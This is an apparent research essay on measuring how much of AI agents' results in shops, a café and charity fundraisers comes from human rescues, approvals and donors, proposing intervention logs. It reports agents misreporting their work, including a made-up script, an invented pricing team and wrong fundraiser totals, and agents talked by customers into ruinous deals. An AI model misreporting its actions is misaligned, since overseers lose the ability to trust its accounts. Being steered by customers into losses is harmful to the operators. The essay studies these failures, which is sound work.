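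Luna chose a replacement too quickly. It recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone steered it towards that choice.

One of the remaining workers told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Workers with so little supervision have to decide for themselves what needs doing, or leave it undone. The staff therefore probably did some of the shop's everyday management themselves, without a request from Luna or a record in any log.

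### The shop's losses

By August 2026 Andon Market had $61,186 left of its $100,000. It had lost around $13,000 in its first weeks, according to bzh.life, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even.

Petersson told TIME that Luna's approach to management and its business decisions had both contributed to the losses. He is surely right that a shop loses sales when it opens late, but this worker's lateness can't explain much of the total. Even if each of the 17 late arrivals had cost the shop a whole day's takings at the break-even rate of $500, that would come to $8,500, less than a quarter of the $38,814 the shop had lost by August. The real figure must be much lower, because the shop was taking less than $500 a day and usually still opened on those days.

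Rent matters more. If the shop paid its rent out of that balance, five months at $7,500 would account for $37,500, almost all of the loss. A good shopkeeper might still have sold enough to cover the rent.

### Mona's café and the people who caught its mistakes

Mona, the lead agent at the Stockholm café, also did its own hiring. Fortune reported that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. Other AI agents under it handled purchasing, messages to customers and logistics. Work these agents pass to each other is not human help, so it doesn't reduce the credit due to the whole system.

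Making coffee is also plain delegation. Mona needed people to make coffee, found them and offered them a job they could refuse. Credit is harder to assign when the baristas caught orders that the café couldn't use. If Mona had asked them to compare each order with the menu and report anything odd, it would deserve credit for a sensible system of checks. If they spoke up unasked, they were doing part of the buyer's job while being paid as baristas. Timing also matters, because spotting a useless order before the supplier ships it saves the money, while spotting it on delivery mostly keeps the agent from repeating the mistake. The order for 3,000 rubber gloves suggests that the café badly needed such checks.

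The café also took up the time of people who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Officials had to deal with a flawed drawing in a permit application. Checking drawings is their job, and human applicants make mistakes too, but a competent café owner would look over a drawing before sending it or pay somebody to do so. Without that step, the officials have to do the checking. Mona can't replace them, and the café's accounts don't include their time.

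Andon Labs obtained Luna's permits, so the lack of similar reports from San Francisco doesn't show that Luna is better at permits than Mona. An agent that does a task badly leaves more visible mistakes than one whose operator quietly does the task for it, and a fair comparison would have to allow for that.

### Twenty-three people in a park

In 2025 the agents in the AI Village held an event in a park, and 23 people came. Unlike the workers in the shop and the café, the guests were neither paid nor under contract to come. That makes the event a purer test of recruiting than Andon Market, where Andon Labs guarantees everyone's pay, although some guests may have come for the novelty.

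Attendance shows that the invitation worked, but somebody also had to run the event. The agents couldn't greet guests, hand things out or deal with a change in the weather, so they depended on people in the park. If the agents realised that they needed a host, found one and explained what to do, they organised the event much as a human planner in another city would. If a viewer or someone at AI Digest saw the gap and offered to fill it, the agents were lucky, and they deserve credit mainly for the invitations and the programme.

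The agents also couldn't see what was happening in the park. They needed people there to tell them or send pictures, and even the figure of 23 depends on somebody having counted.

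## Counting approvals, reminders and rescues

A rescue is a human action that prevents or undoes an agent's mistake. Unlike a painted wall or a full fridge, a rescue usually leaves no visible sign that somebody helped, because the bad order never shipped or the embarrassing email never went out. The as-run result includes the benefit of every rescue but doesn't show how many there were.

The best published collection of rescues is in Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025). It covers the seven office vending machines, run by six models, that served more than 500 users and had sold over $14,000 of goods by August 2025. Those models are now well over a year old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how often today's agents need rescuing, but rescues are still just as hard to count.

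### Mistakes that never reached the accounts

One agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, announced a Happy Hour during which everything cost $1, even special orders. When a customer asked whether that included a Tesla Cybertruck, the agent said it did and added one to a $14 bill with three tungsten cubes and a bundle of other goods.

The agent also sold store credit, at $1 for every $50 of credit. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Ben offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit. Ben told it to recalculate, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought. Andon Labs counts this as a $49,000 loss, more than three times the total sales of all seven machines. Ben had spent only $13 of the credit on goods by then.

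When somebody asked whether Happy Hour made financial sense, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert. It calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 of revenue. At $1 an item, it had promised about 40 items at an average cost of more than $12,000, so a few very expensive ones must make up most of the total. The agent asked whether to revise the orders and eventually cancelled them.

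In two other cases, customers deceived an agent. One agent drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to license its language-processing algorithms to the agent's vending business. The email failed human review, so MIT never received it. Another agent agreed to sell Apple laptops for $5 each. It never bought any, because a person had to place the order.

None of this shows up in the machines' sales. The $14,000 figure alone doesn't distinguish an agent that offered a car for $1 and then cancelled the order from one that never made the offer.

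### Happy Hour with and without the staff

One way to show a rescue is to keep two ledgers, one for what happened and one for what would have happened if the staff had done nothing. The second ledger is partly guesswork. The table is based on the assumption that the agent would have tried to fill its orders, starting with the cheapest, and it leaves out Ben's credits.

| | As run | Without staff |
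|---|---|---|
| Balance at the time of the alert | About $1,001 | About $1,001 |
| Cost of the goods on order | $493,345 | $493,345 |
| What happens to the orders | Agent cancels them | Agent starts buying |
| Spent on the orders | $0 | About $1,001 |
| Refunds to customers | Up to $40 | None, as no cash is left |
| Closing balance | $961 to $1,001 | About $0 |
| Goods still owed to customers | None | About $492,000 worth |
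| Afterwards | Keeps trading | Bankrupt |

The rescue saved the business about $1,000, although on paper the staff helped to prevent a loss of $493,345. The agent had a balance of only $1,001, so nobody would have handed over a car. It would have spent its cash on cubes and snacks and gone bankrupt with the expensive orders unfilled. The rest of the $493,345 was promises to customers, who can't seriously have expected a car for a dollar.

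Even $1,000 may be too high. The balance is suspiciously close to the $1,000 Ben was supposed to have paid, and the agent called his purchase a "major cash injection" in its alert. If the agent counted money that never arrived, it had about $1 to lose.

The possible loss also depends on how the operator sets up payments. An agent that can borrow or use a corporate card can lose more than its balance, and the operator would owe the difference. Luna has a corporate card, so the same mistake at Andon Market might have cost more.

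The $1,000 also excludes the later trade the machine would have lost by going bankrupt. That trade could account for most of a rescue's value to a profitable shop, but it was probably worth little here because none of these machines made a meaningful profit.

The agent may not have needed the staff. Its alert already suggested the right remedy, so it might have cancelled the orders without waiting for an answer. An episode at another deployment gives some reason to doubt that. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand there, and for a while they didn't respond when customers wanted their money back. The agent in charge, also running on Claude 4 Sonnet, complained of more than 30 minutes without a response, wrote at length about a nuclear payment crisis and created many meaningless notes and tasks. This suggests that the model coped badly when nobody answered, though the comparison is loose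 because that agent depended on people to make the refunds, whereas the Happy Hour agent could cancel its own orders.

The person who asked about the finances may have mattered more than the staff, because without that question the agent might never have written to Andon Labs. The alert mentions a warning from someone called Craig, whom the agent considered a trusted advisor and who may have been a customer. A count that excludes only the staff's help would still credit Craig's help to the agent.

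### What to write down

The second ledger is only as accurate as the log it draws on. Somebody has to record six things about each intervention as it happens: the time, who started it, the kind of help, what the agent would have done otherwise, the money at stake and whether the agent asked for help. The table logs Andon Labs' cases this way. Andon Labs published them without dates, so the first column gives the stage at which help arrived instead of the time.

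| Case and stage | Who started it | Kind of help | What the agent would have done | Money at stake | Did the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Hour orders, after the sale | Someone who questioned the finances | Reminder, then probably advice | Unknown; perhaps tried to fill them | Up to about $1,001 | Yes, once prompted |
| Email to MIT, before sending | Human reviewer | Refusal | Sent it | Almost none | No |
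| $5 laptops, before purchase | Operator, through its rule on purchases | Approval gate | Probably tried to buy them | Up to the agent's balance | No |
| Refunds, after customers asked | Agent and customers | Access to payments | Waited | The refunds | Yes |

The hardest entry to fill in is what the agent would have done. A finished email is strong evidence, because the agent had already decided to send it. The agent's answer to a question about its plans is weaker evidence. If there is neither, "unknown" is better than a later guess by someone who knows the outcome. It helps to make the agent state its decision before anyone comments on it, which is how we know that Luna would at first have given a warning to the shop worker who was often late.

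The log should give the money at stake as the most that the agent or its operator could really have lost, and describe other harms in words. For example, the MIT email would have cost the shop nothing, but it would have wasted the time of somebody at the university.

The agent shouldn't keep the log. An agent running on GPT-5 told Axel Backlund that it used a script to fill a shopping basket on Amazon, so that a person only had to make the final click, but it had no such script. Anyone who believed it would have logged a quick approval and missed the work of filling the basket. Another agent, running on the small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, said that at least two people reviewed every price change, and it named four members of the pricing team, all of whom it had made up.

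Andon Labs already had much of the data needed for a proper log. Its staff could read almost every customer conversation on Slack, and it used other language models to monitor the agents for misbehaviour. Those models could also search for moments when somebody helped. But they processed only a short stretch of messages at a time and often couldn't check whether an agent's statements were true, so a person would need to review the results.

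### Three measures that can disagree

A log allows an operator to publish numbers instead of a phrase like Andon Labs' "regular intervention", which could mean once a day or once a month. Three are especially useful:

- **Interventions per week** is the number of interventions divided by the length of the trial in weeks.
- **Share of tasks finished unaided** is the number of tasks that the agent completed properly without an intervention, divided by the number it started.
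- **Value at stake per intervention** is the total money at stake divided by the number of interventions.

Suppose two agents each run a shop for a week. Agent A starts 50 tasks and needs help once on each of 10, with $5 at stake each time. Agent B starts 10 tasks and needs help once on each of four, with $200 at stake each time. Both complete their other tasks alone.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Which looks better? |
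|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per week | 10 | 4 | B |
| Share of tasks finished unaided | 80% | 60% | A |
| Value at stake per intervention | $5 | $200 | A |

Agent B takes up less of its staff's attention mainly because it does less. An operator who wanted to go away for a week should probably choose Agent A, because its 10 mistakes put $50 at risk, compared with $800 for B's four.

An average is easy to distort by accident. If B's staff also logged 30 trivial reminders with $1 at stake in each, B's average value at stake per intervention would fall from $200 to about $24, although its serious mistakes would be just as bad. The weekly total would rise only from $800 to $830, so it is worth publishing too.

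A high unaided share can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is. If an agent finishes 95% of its tasks unaided and does 50 a week, its chance of getting through a week without help is 0.95^50, or about 8%. This assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. If mistakes cluster, weeks without help will be more common, but the other weeks will have more mistakes on average.

### Approvals, early help and unlogged reminders

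Suppose a person approves all 100 of an agent's purchases. The agent made none of them unaided if every approval counts as an intervention, but all of them if only refusals count. The perfect record is weak evidence that the agent could do without approval. If 2% of its purchases were typically bad enough to refuse, it would still have about a 13% chance of making 100 acceptable ones in a row.

The approval gate can affect behaviour even if nobody refuses a purchase. An agent that expects a check may propose only what it thinks will pass, or it may be careless because somebody else will catch the mistake. Customers who know that a person has to place the order can safely joke about ordering a car from a vending machine, and some might have behaved better without that protection. The same uncertainty applies to the purchase check in the second phase of Project Vend. An operator should therefore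 report approvals separately, including how many the agent requested and how many of those requests a person refused or changed.

Helpers may also step in too early. Someone who corrects an agent after one minute never finds out whether it would have noticed the mistake after ten, and the log records a rescue that may have been unnecessary. One solution is for staff to agree on a threshold beforehand. They could, for example, let any mistake with less than $20 at stake run until the end of the day. That would cost a little money, but it would show how many of these mistakes the agent can fix alone.

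Customers' help is the most likely to go unrecorded. Andon Labs found that agents did better when somebody, sometimes a well-meaning customer, reminded them of the profit goal and told them to consider whether a plan was feasible. An operator that logs only its staff's actions will credit the agent for restraint that a customer prompted. At one site, an agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman, so a customer's advice could strongly influence the agent's decisions.

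Agents need more rescues when customers try to trick them, so the number of rescues depends partly on the customers. An agent in a dentist's waiting room might need fewer rescues than a better agent at an AI company, where customers may try to trick it more often.

### What happened when California counted takeovers

Companies that test self-driving cars have had similar problems with their count of "disengagements". A disengagement occurs when the car's self-driving mode is switched off because the technology failed or because safety required a human to take over at once (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). From 2014, California made the companies report every disengagement each year. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 self-driven miles in 2018 and said that the rate had halved.

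But companies had a lot of freedom over what to count. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) warned that one company might report an event that another would leave out. Safety drivers were told to take over if they had any concern, and often there was no real problem, according to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, said that its drivers sometimes took over just as a courtesy to other motorists. He also complained, in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, that the reports were pushing companies to test in easier places. An operator of office shops could similarly lower its count of human interventions by choosing polite customers.

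Some teams examined each takeover afterwards to estimate how serious the event would have been without it. This gives a smaller count of "necessary interventions", which is closer to what we want to know about an agent. Templeton, in *What do California disengagement reports tell us*, believed that Waymo's cars went much further than 11,000 miles between necessary interventions, but Waymo had not published that number for a long time. Outsiders would also have had to trust the company's judgement of its own cars. A shop's operator has the same conflict of interest when it estimates what its agent would have done without help.

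In February 2026, the California DMV cautioned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* that disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports covered only cars with testing permits, so a company did not have to report disengagements in its commercial service.

California dropped the reports in April 2026. Most of the events that companies must report instead leave less room for interpretation. For example, hard braking in a test counts if the car slows by more than 5 metres per second every second for at least half a second, loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, and is on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. According to the Assembly's paper, they have to state how many minutes it was stuck and what they tried before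 a person took over.

A shop's operator could define events just as precisely, such as orders that cost more than the agent's balance, refunds that took more than a day, and mornings when the shop opened late. Counting these would take less judgement than counting rescues. More human help would still make the counts look better, so the operator would have to report them next to the intervention log.

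### Research tasks finished unaided

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the coding agents used by its own researchers finished, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The September edition reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. An agent can therefore succeed much more often with help than without it, and a shop's operator should publish both rates.

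The share also varies with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring model training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single figure for a shop could hide even bigger differences. If an agent answers 95 customers alone but needs rescuing on all five of its orders, it has finished 95% of its tasks unaided, yet it shouldn't be trusted to buy anything.

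OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave its agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the figures may overstate how much the agents improved. People learn which jobs an agent does well, and if they give it more of those, the share it completes without help rises even if the agent stays the same. Shop staff could likewise learn to keep the difficult orders for themselves.

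Somebody also has to decide whether a task succeeded. In September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Some failures aren't the agent's fault. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks, and that the agents' tools can break. He adjusted OpenAI's data for this and still estimated that the agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An office agent shouldn't be blamed for a broken checkout either, so the log should show whether a person fixed the agent's mistake or a problem it didn't cause.

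Anthropic uses a looser standard. By its assessment, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude-led work could therefore include kinds of help that OpenAI's unaided share excludes, so the 26% and the 46% can't be compared.

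Researchers give agents tasks one at a time, but in a shop it's often unclear where one task ends and the next begins. Happy Hour could count as one failed task (the decision to sell everything for $1) or as about 40 (one for each item sold). If the agent completed 60 other tasks unaided that week, it would have completed 98% of its tasks unaided by the first method and 60% by the second. An operator needs to choose the method before the trial starts, because afterwards they will be tempted to pick the one that gives the better number.

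## Separating the agents' work from what donors and customers brought

An intervention log records what people did for an agent, but not why they gave it money. All the money in a fundraiser comes from donors, who may give because an agent persuaded them, because they enjoy watching it, or because they support the charity every year anyway. The two AI Village fundraisers show how hard these reasons are to tell apart.

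### 2025: agents in an open chat

In 2025, four agents at a time shared a chat with anyone who wanted to watch. They picked Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to young children, and set up a page on the donation site JustGiving. Supporters in the European Union couldn't donate to that campaign, so the agents made a second page for an anti-malaria charity, as they explained on the JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*.

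Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. Tekofsky reports that it set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public, sent out a press release and posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving. The other agents achieved less. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot before it could promote the campaign there. Several agents typed an email's subject into the recipient field, according to AI Digest's machine-written summary.

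Viewers helped with some of this. One suggested using ChatGPT to make a profile picture for the Twitter account. When Claude made up an email address for a donor it wanted to thank, a person had to point out that the address didn't exist.

Viewers also wasted a lot of the agents' time. On the first day, one viewer got o1 to play the word game Wordle. Others asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, maths exercises in Spanish for somebody's daughter, and a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. AI Digest had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned.

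Some of the people who distracted the agents may also have been donors. A viewer who spent an evening playing Wordle with an agent took the agent's time away from the campaign, but might have grown fond enough of the agents to give $50. Without viewers, the agents would have had less help and fewer distractions, and would probably have lost most of the donations. We don't know how much more work they would have done.

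### 2026: a closed chat and a rule against cold contact

AI Digest closed the chat to viewers after August 2025. Binksmith explains that the early models needed a lot of human help to make any progress, while newer ones could act independently. Organisers still send a message to start each goal, and typically one to four more a week to steer the agents.

Before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for humans, an agent also has to submit the recipient and the text to AI Digest for approval. The organisers approve a message if they expect it to provide substantial value to the person receiving it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who write to them first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

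That rule is sensible against spam but awkward for a fundraiser, because a request for money mostly benefits someone other than the recipient. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, an agent posting as gemini-3-1-pro wrote that the team was still waiting for answers about Reddit, GitHub and the EA Forum. According to AI Digest's summary of the 2026 campaign, also machine-written, the tool for requesting approval arrived on day 378 of the Village, and a bug lost all of that day's requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already posted appeals on the EA Forum, where a reply warned the agents that their comments might be spam.

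The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which they could contact freely. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus had written all but 190 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents.

People kept helping after the chat was closed. A viewer known as Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. Minuteandone also spotted broken links, suggested making a game, and complained that a thank-you letter generator on the campaign site was misleading. Tekofsky fixed the approval tool and urged the agents to be more creative.

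*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which compares long trials of AI agents, nevertheless lists the human role in the Village as "Setup-only". That label is clearly wrong for the 2025 fundraiser. It is more accurate for 2026, but it leaves out the approvals, the steering and an unpaid tester.

### Which total belongs to which dates

The Village's day numbers show that the 2025 fundraiser lasted 38 days, although Tekofsky gives 30. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* lists 2 April 2025 as day 1, which makes 9 May day 38. The agents' appeal of 9 May, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, puts the combined total at $1,984, so that figure covers the 38-day period. The period contained 28 weekdays, so Tekofsky's 30 is probably the number of days the agents ran.

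The 2026 campaign began around the Village's first anniversary, on 2 April. It seems to have ended by about 24 April, since the last day mentioned in AI Digest's summary is day 388. At four hours every weekday, the agents would have run for about 68 hours, similar to the 60 hours in 2025. But the public had about three weeks to donate, compared with five and a half the year before.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
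|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April to 9 May | About 2 to 24 April |
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 (17 and 9 on the two pages) | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Raised per week | About $365 | About $155 |
| New donors per week | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Some people may have given on both pages in 2025, so there could be slightly fewer than 26 individual donors. The donor count comes from the agents' own post, but the amounts raised are easier to check. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows exactly $1,481. The Malaria Consortium page shows $502.26, 74 cents less than the agents' figure.

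The 2026 donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, shows $505 instead of $510, and the charity's page on the same site counts 16 supporters instead of 17. The agents also accepted donations through the charity's own system, and AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* combined the totals from both. A single $5 donation through the charity's system would explain both differences, but that is a guess.

Other statements by the agents were badly wrong. They believed for weeks that the 2025 fundraiser had raised only $232, a figure they had seen on one agent's page. At $235, gemini-3-1-pro declared victory in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* Binksmith corrected them on day 378 (14 April). The post about reaching $205 called the campaign the team's first major project, although the Village had started with a fundraiser a year earlier. Agents' posts are good evidence of what the agents believed,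 but figures for the money raised should come from the donation page wherever possible.

### Did people stop watching?

Tekofsky blamed the fall mainly on a smaller audience. The messages on the 2026 donation page suggest that the donors were the agents' followers. All five messages address the agents or mention the experiment, and only two also mention the cause. One donor congratulated the agents on their anniversary and wrote them a poem. People who leave messages may be unusually attached to the agents, but these donors evidently had not gone looking for a medical charity.

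New donors arrived at about the same rate in both years, which is harder to reconcile with a smaller audience, since that alone should have lowered the rate. The average gift fell by about 60%. If the 17 donors of 2026 had each given the 2025 average, they would have raised about $1,300.

A smaller audience could still have produced as many donors if its members were more enthusiastic or the agents' appeals were better. The closed chat might explain the smaller gifts, since people may give more to an agent they have talked to. One large gift in 2025 could also account for much of the difference. If one donor gave $1,000 that year, the other 25 gave an average of $39 each, not far above the 2026 average. A list of individual gifts would show whether this happened.

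The choice of charity probably doesn't explain the smaller gifts. Another fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders on the same site, run by the organisers of an event called NetHackathon X, raised $1,050 from 15 supporters, an average of $70 each (*Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*).

The gap between the two campaigns opened mainly after the first week, although novelty should have mattered most at the start. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* reported that the 2025 campaign had raised $300 after its first week. The 2026 agents had raised $205 at about the same stage. After that, the 2025 campaign raised about $380 a week and the 2026 campaign about $140. The 2025 audience may have grown as word spread, or the agents may have found better ways to reach it. The 2026 agents spent some of the later weeks believing they had already beaten the record.

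The agents also partly built their own audience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 gained barely ten in 2026. Tekofsky considers GPT models generally poor at social media, so the audience in 2026 may have been smaller partly because GPT-5.4 ran the account.

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, thinks the agents spent too much effort on ways for donors to verify the campaign and too little on reaching donors. The agents had worried that people wouldn't trust a fundraiser run by AI. She accepts that the contact rules made outreach harder, but thinks the agents could have done more within them. The agents built a 29-page website, but it couldn't raise much if few people visited it.

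Promoting the campaign to other AIs may have brought in at least one donation. One message on the donation page came from a person and the Claude agent he works with, who had met the Village's agents during an earlier project. The Village's agents may therefore deserve some credit for that gift, even though the donor was already part of their audience.

### A dozen changes and one difference

The audience was only one of many things that changed between the two campaigns. The last column of the table gives a separate judgement of each change.

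| What changed | 2025 | 2026 | Likely effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Older | Newer, more capable | Up |
| Scaffolding | First version | A year of revisions | Up, probably |
| Viewers in the chat | Allowed | Excluded | Unclear |
| Approaching people | No approval tool | Approval required | Down |
| Main audience for promotion | People on social media | Other AI agents | Down |
| Novelty of the fundraiser | First of its kind | Second | Down |
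| AI agents in ordinary life | Rare | Common at work | Down, probably |
| Time open to donors | 38 days | About 23 days | Down |
| Charity | Two global health charities | Doctors Without Borders | Unclear |
| Donation site | JustGiving | Every.org and the charity's own | Unclear |
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 | Unclear |
| Record to beat | None | Wrongly thought to be $232 | Down, slightly |

With one run per year, twelve possible causes could explain a single difference of $1,474, and any combination that adds up to that amount fits the evidence. The same totals could mean that the agents got better or worse at turning viewers into donors, depending on how many people followed each campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people followed the 2025 campaign and 26 gave, or 0.26%. If 2,000 people followed in 2026, the 17 donors were 0.85% of them, and the agents had become more than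 three times as good. If 10,000 followed again, the share fell to 0.17% and the agents had got worse.

Some of the changes also happened together. AI Digest closed the chat because the models had improved, so the better agents never worked with viewers in the chat. Even a long series of yearly fundraisers wouldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of different rules if the organisers changed the rules every time the models changed.

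### How much one donor can change

In *New YouTube Video*, gemini-3-1-pro counted $350 from 14 donors at one point in the 2026 campaign. One more gift of $100 would have raised the total by 29% without any change in the agents' work. Three more donors later gave a total of $160, which raised it by 46%. A researcher who had compared the two years a few days earlier would have found a noticeably worse result for 2026.

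Chance also affects how many people give. If donors decide independently, a campaign with an expected 17 donors will often get between 13 and 21. At $30 each, equally good work could raise anywhere from $390 to $630. Gift sizes also vary, so the real range is wider.

The 2025 total of $1,984 is an unreliable benchmark for the same reason, even though it is larger. It came from at most 26 people, and one or two of them may have given a big share. If an agent raised $100 more next year, that would be very weak evidence that it was better at fundraising.

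### Four things to record about each donation

An operator can learn much more from a fundraiser by collecting a few facts about each gift. The operator has to collect them during the campaign, because donors forget and some give anonymously.

The first fact is where the donor came from. Agents can use a different link in each place they post, so that the donation page records whether a donor arrived from Twitter, a forum or the Village's own website. But the link shows only the last step. If someone who has watched the Village for months donates after clicking on a tweet, the tweet gets all the credit.

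The operator should therefore also ask about the donor's ties, such as whether the donor works for the operator, knows someone who does, or already follows the project. AliKelDev, who gave near the end of the 2026 campaign, turned out to have verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In a campaign with 17 donors, this is useful evidence about where the money came from, though AI Digest's summary mentions it as a funny coincidence.

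Timing can help connect a gift with an appeal. If three people give within an hour of a forum post and nobody gives for two days on either side, the post probably worked. But timing means little when agents post constantly, because nearly every gift will follow some post within minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 alone wrote a series of 33 posts after joining near the end. It would be better to compare gift times only with messages that people were likely to see, and to log the operator's own publicity alongside them.

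The hardest question is whether the donor would have given anyway. It helps to ask separately whether they would have given to this charity and whether they would have given to any charity. In 2025 the agents advertised on a forum where many readers already give to global health charities, so some donors may have moved money they had planned to give elsewhere. People are not very good at judging what they would have done, and a generous donor may want to flatter the agents. A short question on the thank-you page, with "not sure" as an option, is probably the best an operator can do without putting people off.

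The table shows how this might work for an invented campaign that raised $500.

| Donors | Amount | How they arrived | Tie to the project | Would have given anyway? | Credit to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the operator's staff | $150 | Office chat | Employees | No | Little |
| Three regular viewers | $150 | Live stream | Audience | No | Some, if the agents kept them watching |
| One reader of an agent's post | $50 | Link in the post | None | No | Most |
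| One regular supporter of the charity | $100 | Link in the post | None | Yes | Little |
| One anonymous donor | $50 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The agents persuaded a stranger to give $50 and may have raised another $50 the same way. Their total could reach $250 if we also credit them with donations from viewers they entertained. Entertaining people is a skill that human fundraisers often use. But if the viewers came because an AI was asking, a much less entertaining AI could have raised the same money. An operator should report the viewers' donations separately instead of deciding whether to count them in the agents' total.

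### What the Village's records could show

AI Digest lets researchers apply for nearly complete records of the Village, including about 123,000 chat messages and over a million actions on the agents' computers, with screenshots. These can't show why people gave, but they could answer several questions about the two campaigns:

- **How much did viewers help in 2025?** A researcher could find each message from a viewer, check what the agents did next, and add up the hours that went on games and other requests.
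- **How much did the approval rule cost?** The records should show what the agents asked to post, how long they waited and how much of the campaign they spent on sites for AIs.
- **When did the money arrive?** The agents checked the donation pages often, so their screenshots could narrow down the time of many gifts and the size of some.
- **Did the rules or tools change partway through?** AI Digest provides a dated list of changes to prompts, tools and models.

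AI Digest warns that the agents sometimes misreport what happened, so a researcher should check their statements against the screenshots. The daily summaries are even weaker evidence, because a language model wrote them without seeing what the agents did on their computers.

The most important missing information is about the audience. The data leaves out viewers' accounts, and researchers must agree not to try to identify individuals, so they can't and shouldn't match names on the donation page with people in the chat. AI Digest could publish daily viewer counts for both years, which would test its explanation far better than anything now available.

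### Customers who come to see the AI

Curiosity about AI can raise a shop's sales as well as donations. The reporter in SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) expected Andon Market to get most of its business from AI-obsessed tourists, who might buy a $28 mug as a souvenir. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna conceded that some customers came out of curiosity and argued that quality would have to bring them back.

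A shop could therefore track its sales to returning customers, since card payments usually make it possible to tell first purchases from later ones without identifying anyone. If those sales rise, the shop probably offers customers something beyond the novelty of an AI manager. Tourists rarely return to any shop, so a low share of returning customers would be weaker evidence against the manager in a busy tourist area than in an office.

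Novelty also encouraged the pranks and haggling at the office shop, so profits may improve as the novelty fades, even if the agent gets no better. Anthropic wrote that Claudius gave fewer unwise discounts in the second phase of Project Vend partly because of better prompts and partly because employees were tiring of pressing it for deals. Some of the improvement in the shop's results therefore came from its customers, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how much.

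Customers sometimes supplied both a problem and its solution. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and the agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Without the employees, nobody would have stopped the deal, but probably nobody would have proposed it either. The log should link the two events, because the warning would otherwise look like help with ordinary business, when it only undid a colleague's experiment.

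### The machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were trying less often to trick Claudius, so the company gave a vending machine to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who tested the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend. Anthropic wanted to see how Claudius would cope with hostile customers in a place the company didn't control.

The *Journal*'s own account, Stern's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*, reports that Claude ran the machine at the newspaper's headquarters for several weeks and lost hundreds of dollars. Its stock included a live fish and a PlayStation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, which summarises the newspaper's reporting, adds that the machine arrived in mid-November and that the agent repeatedly cut its prices to zero. The losses exceeded its starting budget.

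At about the same time, loss-making weeks were becoming rare at Anthropic's own sites. The newsroom used some of the same software, so the customers probably made a large difference, but the trials differed in other ways too. The reporters also tried the older set-up, and their machine was new, while Anthropic's staff had had months to lose interest in theirs.

The newsroom result clearly shows that Claudius couldn't resist manipulation. It is much weaker evidence about whether Claudius could run a shop for ordinary customers, because the reporters' job was to get things from it for free, and few vending machines have customers like that. But any public shop will eventually get a few such customers, and one of them can wipe out the profit from many honest sales.

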